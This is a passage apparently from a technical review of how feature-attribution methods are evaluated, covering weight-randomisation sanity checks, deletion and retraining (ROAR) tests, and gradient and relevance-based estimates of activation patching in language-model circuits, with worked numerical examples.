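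A large drop in disagreement after one split also doesn't prove that the model has a natural boundary there. In the smooth function x₁x₂, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the features still interact on both sides of any split on x₂. Yet a split at ½ removes 75% of the disagreement between pure and full effects, measured by squared differences. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth interactions may need many regions, which makes the explanation harder to read.

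When methods agree within a region, the user doesn't have to choose between their rules for dividing interactions or filling in absent features. But the attributions can still depend on the choice of regions. Splitting f on x₂ instead of x₃ also removes the interaction, but all three methods then give (½, 0, 1) at (1, 1, 1) instead of (½, 1, 0). The feature used for the split gets zero because it doesn't vary within a region, even though it determines which formula applies.

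Agreement between methods can also hide differences between models. If x₂ and x₃ always match, splitting on x₂ fixes both. In the region where both are on, f, g = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and h all reduce to x₁ + 2, and marginal and conditional removal both give (½, 0, 0) for every model. An auditor can't learn from these numbers that h ignores x₃. Splitting also doesn't reconcile sensitivity with contribution, since the plain gradient for x₁ is still 1 while its contribution is ½.

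*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between attribution methods as something to control while training a model. When the switches match, f and g fit the data equally well. From a zero baseline, occlusion and Shapley values both give (1, 1, 1) for g, but for f occlusion gives (1, 2, 2). A penalty on disagreement between these two methods would therefore favour g. The attributions would then describe the trained model well, but if the real process follows f, they would not show that neither switch works without the other.

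## Tests that scramble the model or delete features

A test with planted effects needs a function that researchers know in advance. For an ordinary trained network, they can instead replace the weights and check whether the attributions change, or delete the highest-ranked features and measure how far the output or accuracy falls.

### Replacing the trained weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reason that if an attribution describes what a network has learned, it should change once the learned weights are gone. They replace the last layer's weights with random numbers, recompute the attributions for the same image, and compare them with the originals. Then they randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, which classifies photographs.

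A second test shuffles the training labels instead. A new network is trained on the shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them. Attributions that depend on the relationship between images and labels should look different in this network.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomised, and with shuffled labels it still highlighted most of the digit in an image.

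Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, and the attributions still ranked similarly by absolute value. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation near zero for integrated gradients after randomising only the last layer.

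The plain gradient did well because, unlike the other two methods, it doesn't multiply by the image. In a linear model with random weights, the gradient is those weights, which look like white noise. Suppose the model is linear, the baseline is black, and an image has four black pixels and four bright ones. The other two methods give the black pixels zero whatever the weights are, so the four largest attributions always belong to the bright pixels. The top-4 overlap between a trained and a random model is then 1, even if their weights are unrelated.

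Yet those attributions are exactly right for both models. A map that keeps its outline therefore doesn't prove that the method's output is independent of the weights, though it does support the warning from Adebayo and colleagues that looking at the map is a poor way to judge the method.

An untrained network can also produce a convincing outline because of its architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single random 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even the plain gradient shows edges.

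### What a pass is worth

A map that passes the test depends on the weights, but it may not describe them correctly. A method that reversed the order of the gradient's entries would pass as easily as the gradient itself.

The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to predict the digit and another the shape. A good map should highlight a different object for each network. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both did this, and their maps also looked different from those of a random network. The paper concludes that this kind of test gives no reason to prefer either method. A photograph with one object has no second object for a trained network to ignore, so an edge detector can look just as selective.

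But finding the right object is easier than dividing a score among pixels. Guided backpropagation could find the object and still miss the features that lower the output, as it did in the two-input network p.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) revises the test by comparing how two networks pass credit back from the output, as well as the maps that result. It treats the backward pass as a random walk from the output to the input, in which the network determines the probability of each path. If P and Q are the probabilities of a path in the two networks, the Hellinger distance between them is

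H = √(1 − Σ √(PQ))

where the sum runs over all paths. The distance is 0 if every path is equally likely in both networks and 1 if they have no path in common.

The tests used two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The distance rose as soon as the first layer was randomised and levelled off near the value for a fully random network. Some maps changed much less. In ViT-B/16, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with its original map after full randomisation, the highest of any method. Another version kept 0.341 in VGG-16. According to the paper, these maps do fail the original test, but the information is lost in the last step, where many paths are combined into one number per pixel.

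However, the distance can be large even when changes inside a network make no difference to its behaviour. Suppose two networks both compute ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), but the hidden unit that handles x₁ in one handles x₂ in the other. They have the same outputs and gradients everywhere, but when both inputs are positive they have no path in common, so H = 1.

### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test measures whether the features with high attributions affect the output. Researchers rank the pixels of an image by attribution, replace the top few per cent with a neutral value such as black or the average colour, and record the network's score for the class. They repeat this until the image is blank. The faster the score falls, the better the ranking. An insertion test starts with a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking makes the score rise quickly. The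 area under the curve of scores summarises the result of each test.

For f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with zero as the neutral value, three rankings give these outputs after each step.

| Ranking | Deletion, from 3 | Insertion, from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 3 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 3 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 3 |

The last ranking scores best of the three on deletion and worst on insertion. It puts x₂ first and x₃ last, although they have identical roles in f. Deleting x₂ removes the whole product, so deleting x₃ next would have no further effect. A ranking can therefore score well on deletion by ordering the removals efficiently, without describing the model accurately. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wang and Wang that makes the same point by optimising the deletion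 order directly.

Deletion and randomisation tests can also rank methods differently. *Playing the Network Backward* deleted up to 20% of the pixels in 565 photographs and measured the area under the curve for ViT-B/16, where lower is better. The plain gradient had the worst score in the main comparison, 8.08. The version of LRP whose map had changed least under randomisation scored 6.97, and the best method, an LRP variant designed for transformers, scored 6.43. The method that best matched the outlines of objects scored 7.48.

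The main objection to deletion tests is that an image with missing pixels looks unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it.

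They also built a dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, and deleted the uninformative ones first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the deletions reached the informative ones.

### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built a benchmark called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute attributions for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and train new ResNet-50s from scratch. They average the accuracy of five networks for each setting. If an attribution method ranks the useful pixels highest, replacing them should leave the new networks with low accuracy.

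They also tried the reverse, keeping the top-ranked pixels and deleting the rest, so higher accuracy is better. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on a tenth of the pixels. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs.

| Ranking | ImageNet: lowest tenth left (ROAR) | ImageNet: highest tenth left | Birdsnap: lowest tenth left (ROAR) | Birdsnap: highest tenth left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
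| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 37.2% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 65.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% | 60.3% | 62.6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% | 59.8% | 62.6% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% | 12.4% | 55.3% |

In the ROAR columns, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random. The full results show one exception, in which guided backpropagation slightly beat random when only 10% of pixels were deleted, although Hooker and colleagues say all three methods did worse at every level of deletion. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse than the plain gradient on Birdsnap. Networks trained without the 90% of pixels it ranked highest were 65.0% accurate, compared with 66.7% on intact images. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input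 Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where accuracy did not fall for integrated gradients, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were deleted.

SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, did far better than the rest under ROAR. One likely reason is that it removed whole objects, as Hooker and colleagues noticed, while the other methods removed scattered pixels, whose colour a network can often infer from their neighbours. On ImageNet, however, the tenth of pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared ranked highest was no more useful than a random tenth.

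Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested the effect of the deleted region's shape without using any attributions. On another set of bird photographs, a retrained network was 71% accurate when they deleted a random half of the pixels, but 28% accurate when they deleted a single random rectangle covering half the image. They also blurred the maps from real attribution methods, which improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add any information about the network.

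### The sign problem

Cai and colleagues trace the poor ROAR results to an assumption that deleting the top-ranked features leaves almost no information about the label. The assumption holds only if the attribution method finds every informative feature in the data. But attributions describe the features that one network uses, which may be only some of the informative ones.

ROAR's order of deletion makes this worse because it ranks attributions with their signs, so it deletes the features with the most negative attributions last. A negative attribution often means that a feature supports another class, and such features can be highly informative.

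Suppose a vertical stroke appears in equal numbers of 1s and 7s. It is evidence for a 1, so it has a positive attribution in images of 1s and a negative one in images of 7s. ROAR deletes the stroke from the 1s and leaves it in the 7s. Before deletion, half the images with the stroke were 7s. Afterwards all of them are, and the retrained network can learn this. Cai and colleagues prove that deletion makes such shared features more informative. Their handwritten-digit examples include a 7 reduced to a shape like a 1 and a 9 reduced to a 4.

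Hooker and colleagues' results fit this account. For integrated gradients on ImageNet, the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tenths of the pixels were both more useful than a random tenth, as expected if large positive and large negative attributions both mark informative pixels. When they ranked pixels by squared attributions, which ignores the sign, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. This ranking is also more natural for the plain gradient, since a slope of −5 indicates as much sensitivity as a slope of 5.

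Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of deleting them. Hooker and colleagues had dismissed this test because it barely separated the methods. The extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) argues that Hooker and colleagues' comparison mixed signed and unsigned attributions, which made ROAR look better at telling methods apart. It gives the following accuracies with a tenth of the pixels left.

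| Dataset | Pixels left | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Lowest tenth (ROAR) | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | Highest tenth | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lowest tenth (ROAR) | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Highest tenth | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| STL-10 | Lowest tenth (ROAR) | 60.2% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
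| STL-10 | Highest tenth | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 72.0% |

Under ROAR, every method did worse than a random ranking. When the highest-ranked pixels were kept instead of removed, integrated gradients came first on all three datasets, followed by SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. The lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

For larger networks, Cai and colleagues avoid full retraining by freezing the hidden layers and retraining only the last layer on a tenth of the training images. They do this once after deleting the lowest-ranked pixels and once after deleting those with the largest absolute attributions, then measure the area between the two accuracy curves, where a larger area is better.

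| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Gradient times input | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| Expected gradients | 20.7 | 15.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Integrated gradients with added noise | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated gradients nearly failed on Swin-T. Cai and colleagues suggest that the straight path may run through a long flat region, or that interactions may cancel along it. They illustrate the cancellation with (x₁ − x₂)², for which integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are zero for both features. They argue that adding noise solves the problem, but in this example the slopes are 2(x₁ − x₂) and −2(x₁ − x₂), so zero-mean noise averages out and both attributions stay at zero. A flat region is the more plausible explanation.

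The corrected ranking is also not fully neutral. Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to rank first, and they treat that result as evidence that the new test works. They also replace deleted pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may favour that method. On MNIST, multiplying by the image concentrates attributions on the ink, not the black background, so some of the advantage could come from the image instead of the network.

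Keeping pixels can leak the label too. If a useless method kept the left half of every image the network classified as a cat and the right half of every image it classified as a dog, a retrained network could recover those predictions from which half was missing.

### When two features carry the same information

Redundant features can make a correct attribution look wrong even if no attribution is negative. Take h = x₁ + 2x₂, where x₃ is a copy of x₂, x₁ is independent of both, and each feature is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gradient (1, 2, 0) correctly ranks x₂ first. Suppose a test either deletes the top-ranked feature or deletes all the others, and replaces each deleted feature with its average, ½. The table shows the mean squared error in predicting h's original output.

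| Feature ranked first | Delete it, same model | Delete it and retrain | Keep only it and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ (correct) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| x₁ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| x₃ (not used by h) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the deletion columns, a larger error counts in favour of the ranking. Without retraining, the ranking that puts x₂ first scores best, as it should. With retraining, the model uses x₃ in place of x₂, as it did for the LOCO scores, so the wrong ranking, which puts x₁ first, looks best.

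Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a feature is deleted, so they test several levels of deletion. Testing several levels doesn't help here, because deleting in the correct order, x₂, x₁, x₃, gives errors of 0, 0.25 and 1.25, while deleting x₁ before x₂ gives 0.25, 0.25 and 1.25. They also advise masking any feature the model ignores before retraining. This would fix the example above, but not x₁ + 1.9x₂ + 0.1x₃, which uses both copies but relies almost entirely on one.

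Keeping features and retraining gives x₂ and x₃ the same score, because they contain the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes deletion without retraining as measuring a particular model, and ROAR as more an indicator of which features matter in the dataset. ROAR therefore can't show that h doesn't use x₃, though deletion without retraining can. The randomisation test can't show this either, because a method that swapped the attributions of x₂ and x₃ would still respond to every change in the weights.

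## Tests inside language models

Deleting features tests an attribution only indirectly. Inside a network, researchers can check a gradient more directly. They take a component's activation from one prompt, insert it while the model processes another, and compare the resulting change in output with the change the gradient predicts.

### Activation patching and its approximation

The measurement is called activation patching, and it needs two prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used the clean prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Jessica". In their reference prompt, Ashley gives the drink, so either of the other names would fit. To test a component, they run the model on the clean prompt, replace that component's activation with its value from the reference prompt, and let the rest of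 the model run as usual. If m(a) is some measure of the output when the component's activation is a, the effect of changing a to a′ is

m(a′) − m(a)

The measure could be the logit of "Jessica" minus that of "Michael".

Each component needs its own run of the model, and there can be billions of components. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), because they count each neuron separately at each token.

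Attribution patching avoids these runs by replacing m with a straight line through the clean activation:

m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Subtracting m(a) leaves the estimated effect, (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a. One run on each prompt and one backward pass give this estimate for every component. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that this is essentially gradient times input with a baseline, applied to internal activations instead of inputs.

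Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are internal activations and the rest of the model computes f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃. If all three are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the reference prompt, attribution patching predicts the effect of patching each activation exactly. But the sum of these effects still counts the interaction term 2x₂x₃ twice, as it does with occlusion.

### Saturation, normalisation and cancellation

The straight-line estimate can fail badly in attention heads, which copy information between tokens. A head multiplies a query from the current token by a key from each available token to get one score per token. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors.

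With two tokens, the first token's attention weight is 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s is the difference between the two scores. Suppose s is 6 on the clean prompt, and replacing a key lowers it to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. Attribution patching misses most of this change because it has the same saturation problem as plain gradients. The slope at s = 6 is only 0.0025, so the predicted change is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02.

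Kramár and colleagues fix it by recomputing the softmax with the replaced query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, this gives the correct change in the weight. Correcting all the queries and keys together takes less computation than two extra runs of the model.

Normalisation layers cause a different error, because they rescale all of a token's activations together. Suppose a simplified layer divides a vector by its length. For the vector (4, 3), the first output is 4/5 = 0.8. Removing a component that contributed 3 to the first entry leaves (1, 3) and lowers the output to 0.32, a change of −0.48. The gradient predicts a change of only −0.22. Kramár and colleagues report that Neel Nanda had earlier recommended treating the length as a constant, which here predicts −0.6. This is closer, but it ignores the change in the vector's length.

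Effects along different paths can also cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is only 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. Kramár and colleagues therefore block the gradient through one layer at a time, average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, and rescale the average slightly. In a model with 36 layers, this would raise the estimate in the example from 0.1 to about 0.38, which is still too low but makes the component harder to miss.

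They call attribution patching with both corrections AtP*, and tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used the estimates to decide which components to patch first. Patching easily catches estimates that are too high, but important components with low estimates may never get tested. Even uncorrected attribution patching found the important components with fewer model runs than methods that patched groups or random subsets, and the corrections generally helped further. In a factual-recall test on the 12-billion-parameter model, most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing the softmax. Blocking layers helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation depends on the prompts.

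The study measured whether the estimates ranked components correctly, not whether their sizes were accurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) had compared estimated and true effect sizes for connections between components and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, but the paper's conclusion that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two doesn't follow from this. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the estimates and the true effects have almost the same spread. The slope is well below 1 because the estimates are noisy, not because they are generally too large.

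### Integrated gradients for circuits

Hanna and colleagues used integrated gradients to deal with saturation. They averaged the gradient over five points on the straight line between the two prompts' token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens), and multiplied the average by the change in the component's activation. In the attention example, if the score difference moves steadily from −2 to 6, five points give an estimate of −0.78, which is much closer to the true −0.88 than the plain gradient's estimate of −0.02.

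The method doesn't preserve completeness in general, because internal activations don't change at a constant rate when the embeddings do. Suppose the input x moves from 0 to 1, an internal unit computes u = x², and the output is u². The output's average slope with respect to u is ⅔, so the unit gets ⅔, although patching it changes the output by 1. Interpolating u directly would give exactly 1, but Hanna and colleagues note that this takes longer in deeper models and performed about as well as their version.

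Attribution patching with integrated gradients was tested on GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 connections between its components, using six tasks such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. On every task, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those from true patching, higher than plain attribution patching achieved. But its estimation error was not consistently smaller, and plain attribution patching ranked the full set of connections more like true patching did. Integrated gradients did better mainly among the 50 or so most important connections.

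Hanna and colleagues then used the scores to select a circuit, a small set of connections meant to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. They gave every other connection its activation from the reference prompt. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on the reference prompt.

The largest differences were in subject-verb agreement and naming categories, such as "gems" for diamonds. In the agreement task, circuits from plain attribution patching failed completely until they had 1,000 connections, partly because they lacked an essential connection from the token embeddings to an early layer. On sentences like the one about Michael and Jessica, however, circuits from either gradient method levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those from true patching quickly passed 0.8.

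Averaging gradients along a path also makes it possible to use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predicted probabilities are from the original ones. A single gradient at the clean prompt doesn't work because the divergence is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero for every component. Elsewhere along the path, the gradient usually isn't zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) counts it as an advantage that researchers typically judge circuits by the same divergence. But judging circuits by KL divergence favors those that were chosen using it.

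Integrated gradients are still used for this purpose. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), for example, uses them to look for the parts of language models responsible for overstated confidence.

### Relevance propagation in transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs extra rules for transformers, because attention multiplies activations by one another and applies a softmax. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) provides these rules. It splits credit equally between two activations that are multiplied together, and it uses a first-order approximation for the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on several language and vision models, including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b, and report that it was more faithful than existing methods.

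Equal splitting violates implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. Equal splitting gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give each input 8 in both cases.

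The softmax rule has a similar problem. If Zᵢ is the score for token i, Aᵢ its weight and Rᵢ the credit that reaches the weight, the score receives

Zᵢ(Rᵢ − Aᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

If two attention scores are 2 and 0, and all the credit, 1 unit, reaches the first weight, the scores receive 0.24 and 0. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the softmax's output unchanged, but the scores now receive 0.36 and −0.12. Adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, so two transformers that compute the same function can get different attributions.

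You et al. also compared AttnLRP with an older version that treats attention weights as constants and passes credit only through the values. On two sets of reviews, using BERT, the older version's scores correlated better with the effect of removing each token, mainly because of how it treats the middle and later layers. AttnLRP had done better on insertion and deletion tests, so which version does better depends on the test.

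*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which keeps the change in activation from the attribution-patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation. The method treats the scale in each normalisation layer as a constant and replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of output to input. For GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the slope at an input of 1 is 1.08 and the ratio is 0.84. Replacing that input with 0 lowers the output by 0.84, so the ratio gives the exact change and the slope overestimates it.

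Jafari and colleagues tested eight models on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Michael and Jessica. The table shows the correlation with true patching for six of them. The residual stream is the running total that all components add their outputs to. MLP blocks are the layers of neurons between attention layers.

| Model | Residual stream: gradient | RelP | Attention: gradient | RelP | MLP: gradient | RelP |
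|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Relevance patching had a higher correlation than the gradient in every comparison except attention in GPT-2 Small. The largest gain, from 0.01 to 0.96, was for the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large. That gain is not typical, since the gradient's correlation for MLP blocks in Gemma2-2B was already 0.91.

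Neither method did well on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. Relevance patching's correlation of 0.62 for the MLP blocks means that it accounted for less than 40% of the variation in their true effects. Its correlation for the residual stream also fell as models got larger within each of the three families that had more than one model. A single task can't establish a trend, but these results give little reason to expect correlations of 0.95 in much larger models.

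### Compensation in attention

Sometimes the gradient and true patching both misleadingly show that a component has no effect. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and token values of 1, 1 and 0, which produce an output of 1. If we suppress the first token's score, its weight moves to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Suppressing only the second token's score also leaves the output unchanged, but suppressing both scores changes it.

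They prove that the gradient is close to zero in such cases. If gⱼ is the slope of the output with respect to token j's weight sⱼ, the slope with respect to its score is

sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Two tokens with the same value have the same g, so the difference in g between them is zero. Any other token adds almost nothing if its weight is tiny.

Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass in three ways. It treats the normalisation scale as a constant, halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied, and computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even. With scores of 5, 5 and 0 and the same token values, the gradient for the first score is 0.0017, and doubling the temperature raises it to 0.0095. Lowering both scores of 5 to 0 would change the output by −0.33. The ordinary gradient predicts a change of −0.02 and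 the modified gradient predicts −0.09, which is closer but still less than a third of the joint effect.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark for finding circuits. The score compares circuits of different sizes with the full model, and a score of 1 means that the circuits perform as well as the full model on average.

| Method | Average over 11 tests | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
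|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| True patching of each connection | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

GIM beat integrated gradients in all 11 tests, which cover four models up to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. It also beat true patching in both tests on Qwen-2.5. This is possible because true patching scores connections one at a time, while the benchmark removes many at once.

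But a score of 2.13 means the circuits performed much better than the full model, presumably because they left out connections that lower performance. A circuit can outperform the model without reproducing how it behaves. On a second score, which measures how far circuits are from the full model, GIM and integrated gradients did about equally well.

### Attribution to tokens and learned features

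Edin and colleagues also used GIM to attribute predictions to tokens, across seven models and six datasets. One test removes the highest-ranked tokens and measures how far the prediction falls, so a larger drop is better. The table shows the results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, for the five models for which AttnLRP was available.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
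|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| AttnLRP | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

AttnLRP and GIM performed similarly, and their scores varied much less across models than those of the other two methods. Integrated gradients scored close to zero on five of the six datasets with the smaller Qwen model, but between 0.46 and 0.67 with the larger one. On Gemma-2 2B, integrated gradients slightly outscored GIM on three datasets.

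The effect of individual parts of GIM also depended on the model. Without the constant normalisation scale, the score on BoolQ fell from 0.68 to 0.45 for the smaller Qwen model but rose from 0.61 to 0.67 for the larger one. Removing it raised the score for the larger model on five of the six datasets. Researchers have nonetheless started to build on such token scores. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), for instance, uses AttnLRP's rules to score tokens in multimodal models.

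A single neuron often has no clear meaning, so researchers also attribute outputs to features from sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that express a model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features for every 500 neurons. Having so few features to test makes true patching more practical.

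Jafari and colleagues used such features to study subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and needed only one backward pass. However, the features don't fully reproduce the activations. Performance fell severely when the leftover error in the residual stream was removed, so the features were missing something the task needs. Jafari and colleagues tested features only on this small model.

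### Limits of patching as a reference

The effect of a patch depends on what replaces the activation. Hanna and colleagues use a third name in their reference sentences, which leaves the two original names about equally likely. Jafari and colleagues swap the two names, which reverses the answer. The two papers' correlations therefore describe different replacements, even though the task has the same name. Hanna and colleagues also cite advice against replacing activations with zeros, because values outside the normal range may break the model even if the component is unimportant. Activations from a real prompt stay within that range, but combining them with the rest of the clean run can still create a state that no prompt produces.

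The result also depends on which prompt receives the inserted activation. Running the reference prompt and inserting a single clean activation measures the component's pure effect instead of its full effect. For x₂ in f, this gives 0 instead of 2.

Patching one component at a time can miss components that compensate for each other, as in the attention example. Later components can also change their behaviour in response to a patch, and the measured effect includes that response. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes path patching, which restricts the replacement to a particular route through the network. This can separate direct effects from indirect ones, but the researcher has to choose the route.

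Attributions that closely match patching can still disagree between models. Patching x₃ changes the output of f but not of h = x₁ + 2x₂, even if the two models agree on all the data, so accurate estimates of the patch's effect must differ too. Attributions to internal components can differ even between networks that compute the same function, since their hidden units may have swapped roles. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses both integrated gradients and relevance patching to study how consistent circuits are, which is a separate question from how well either method approximates a patch.
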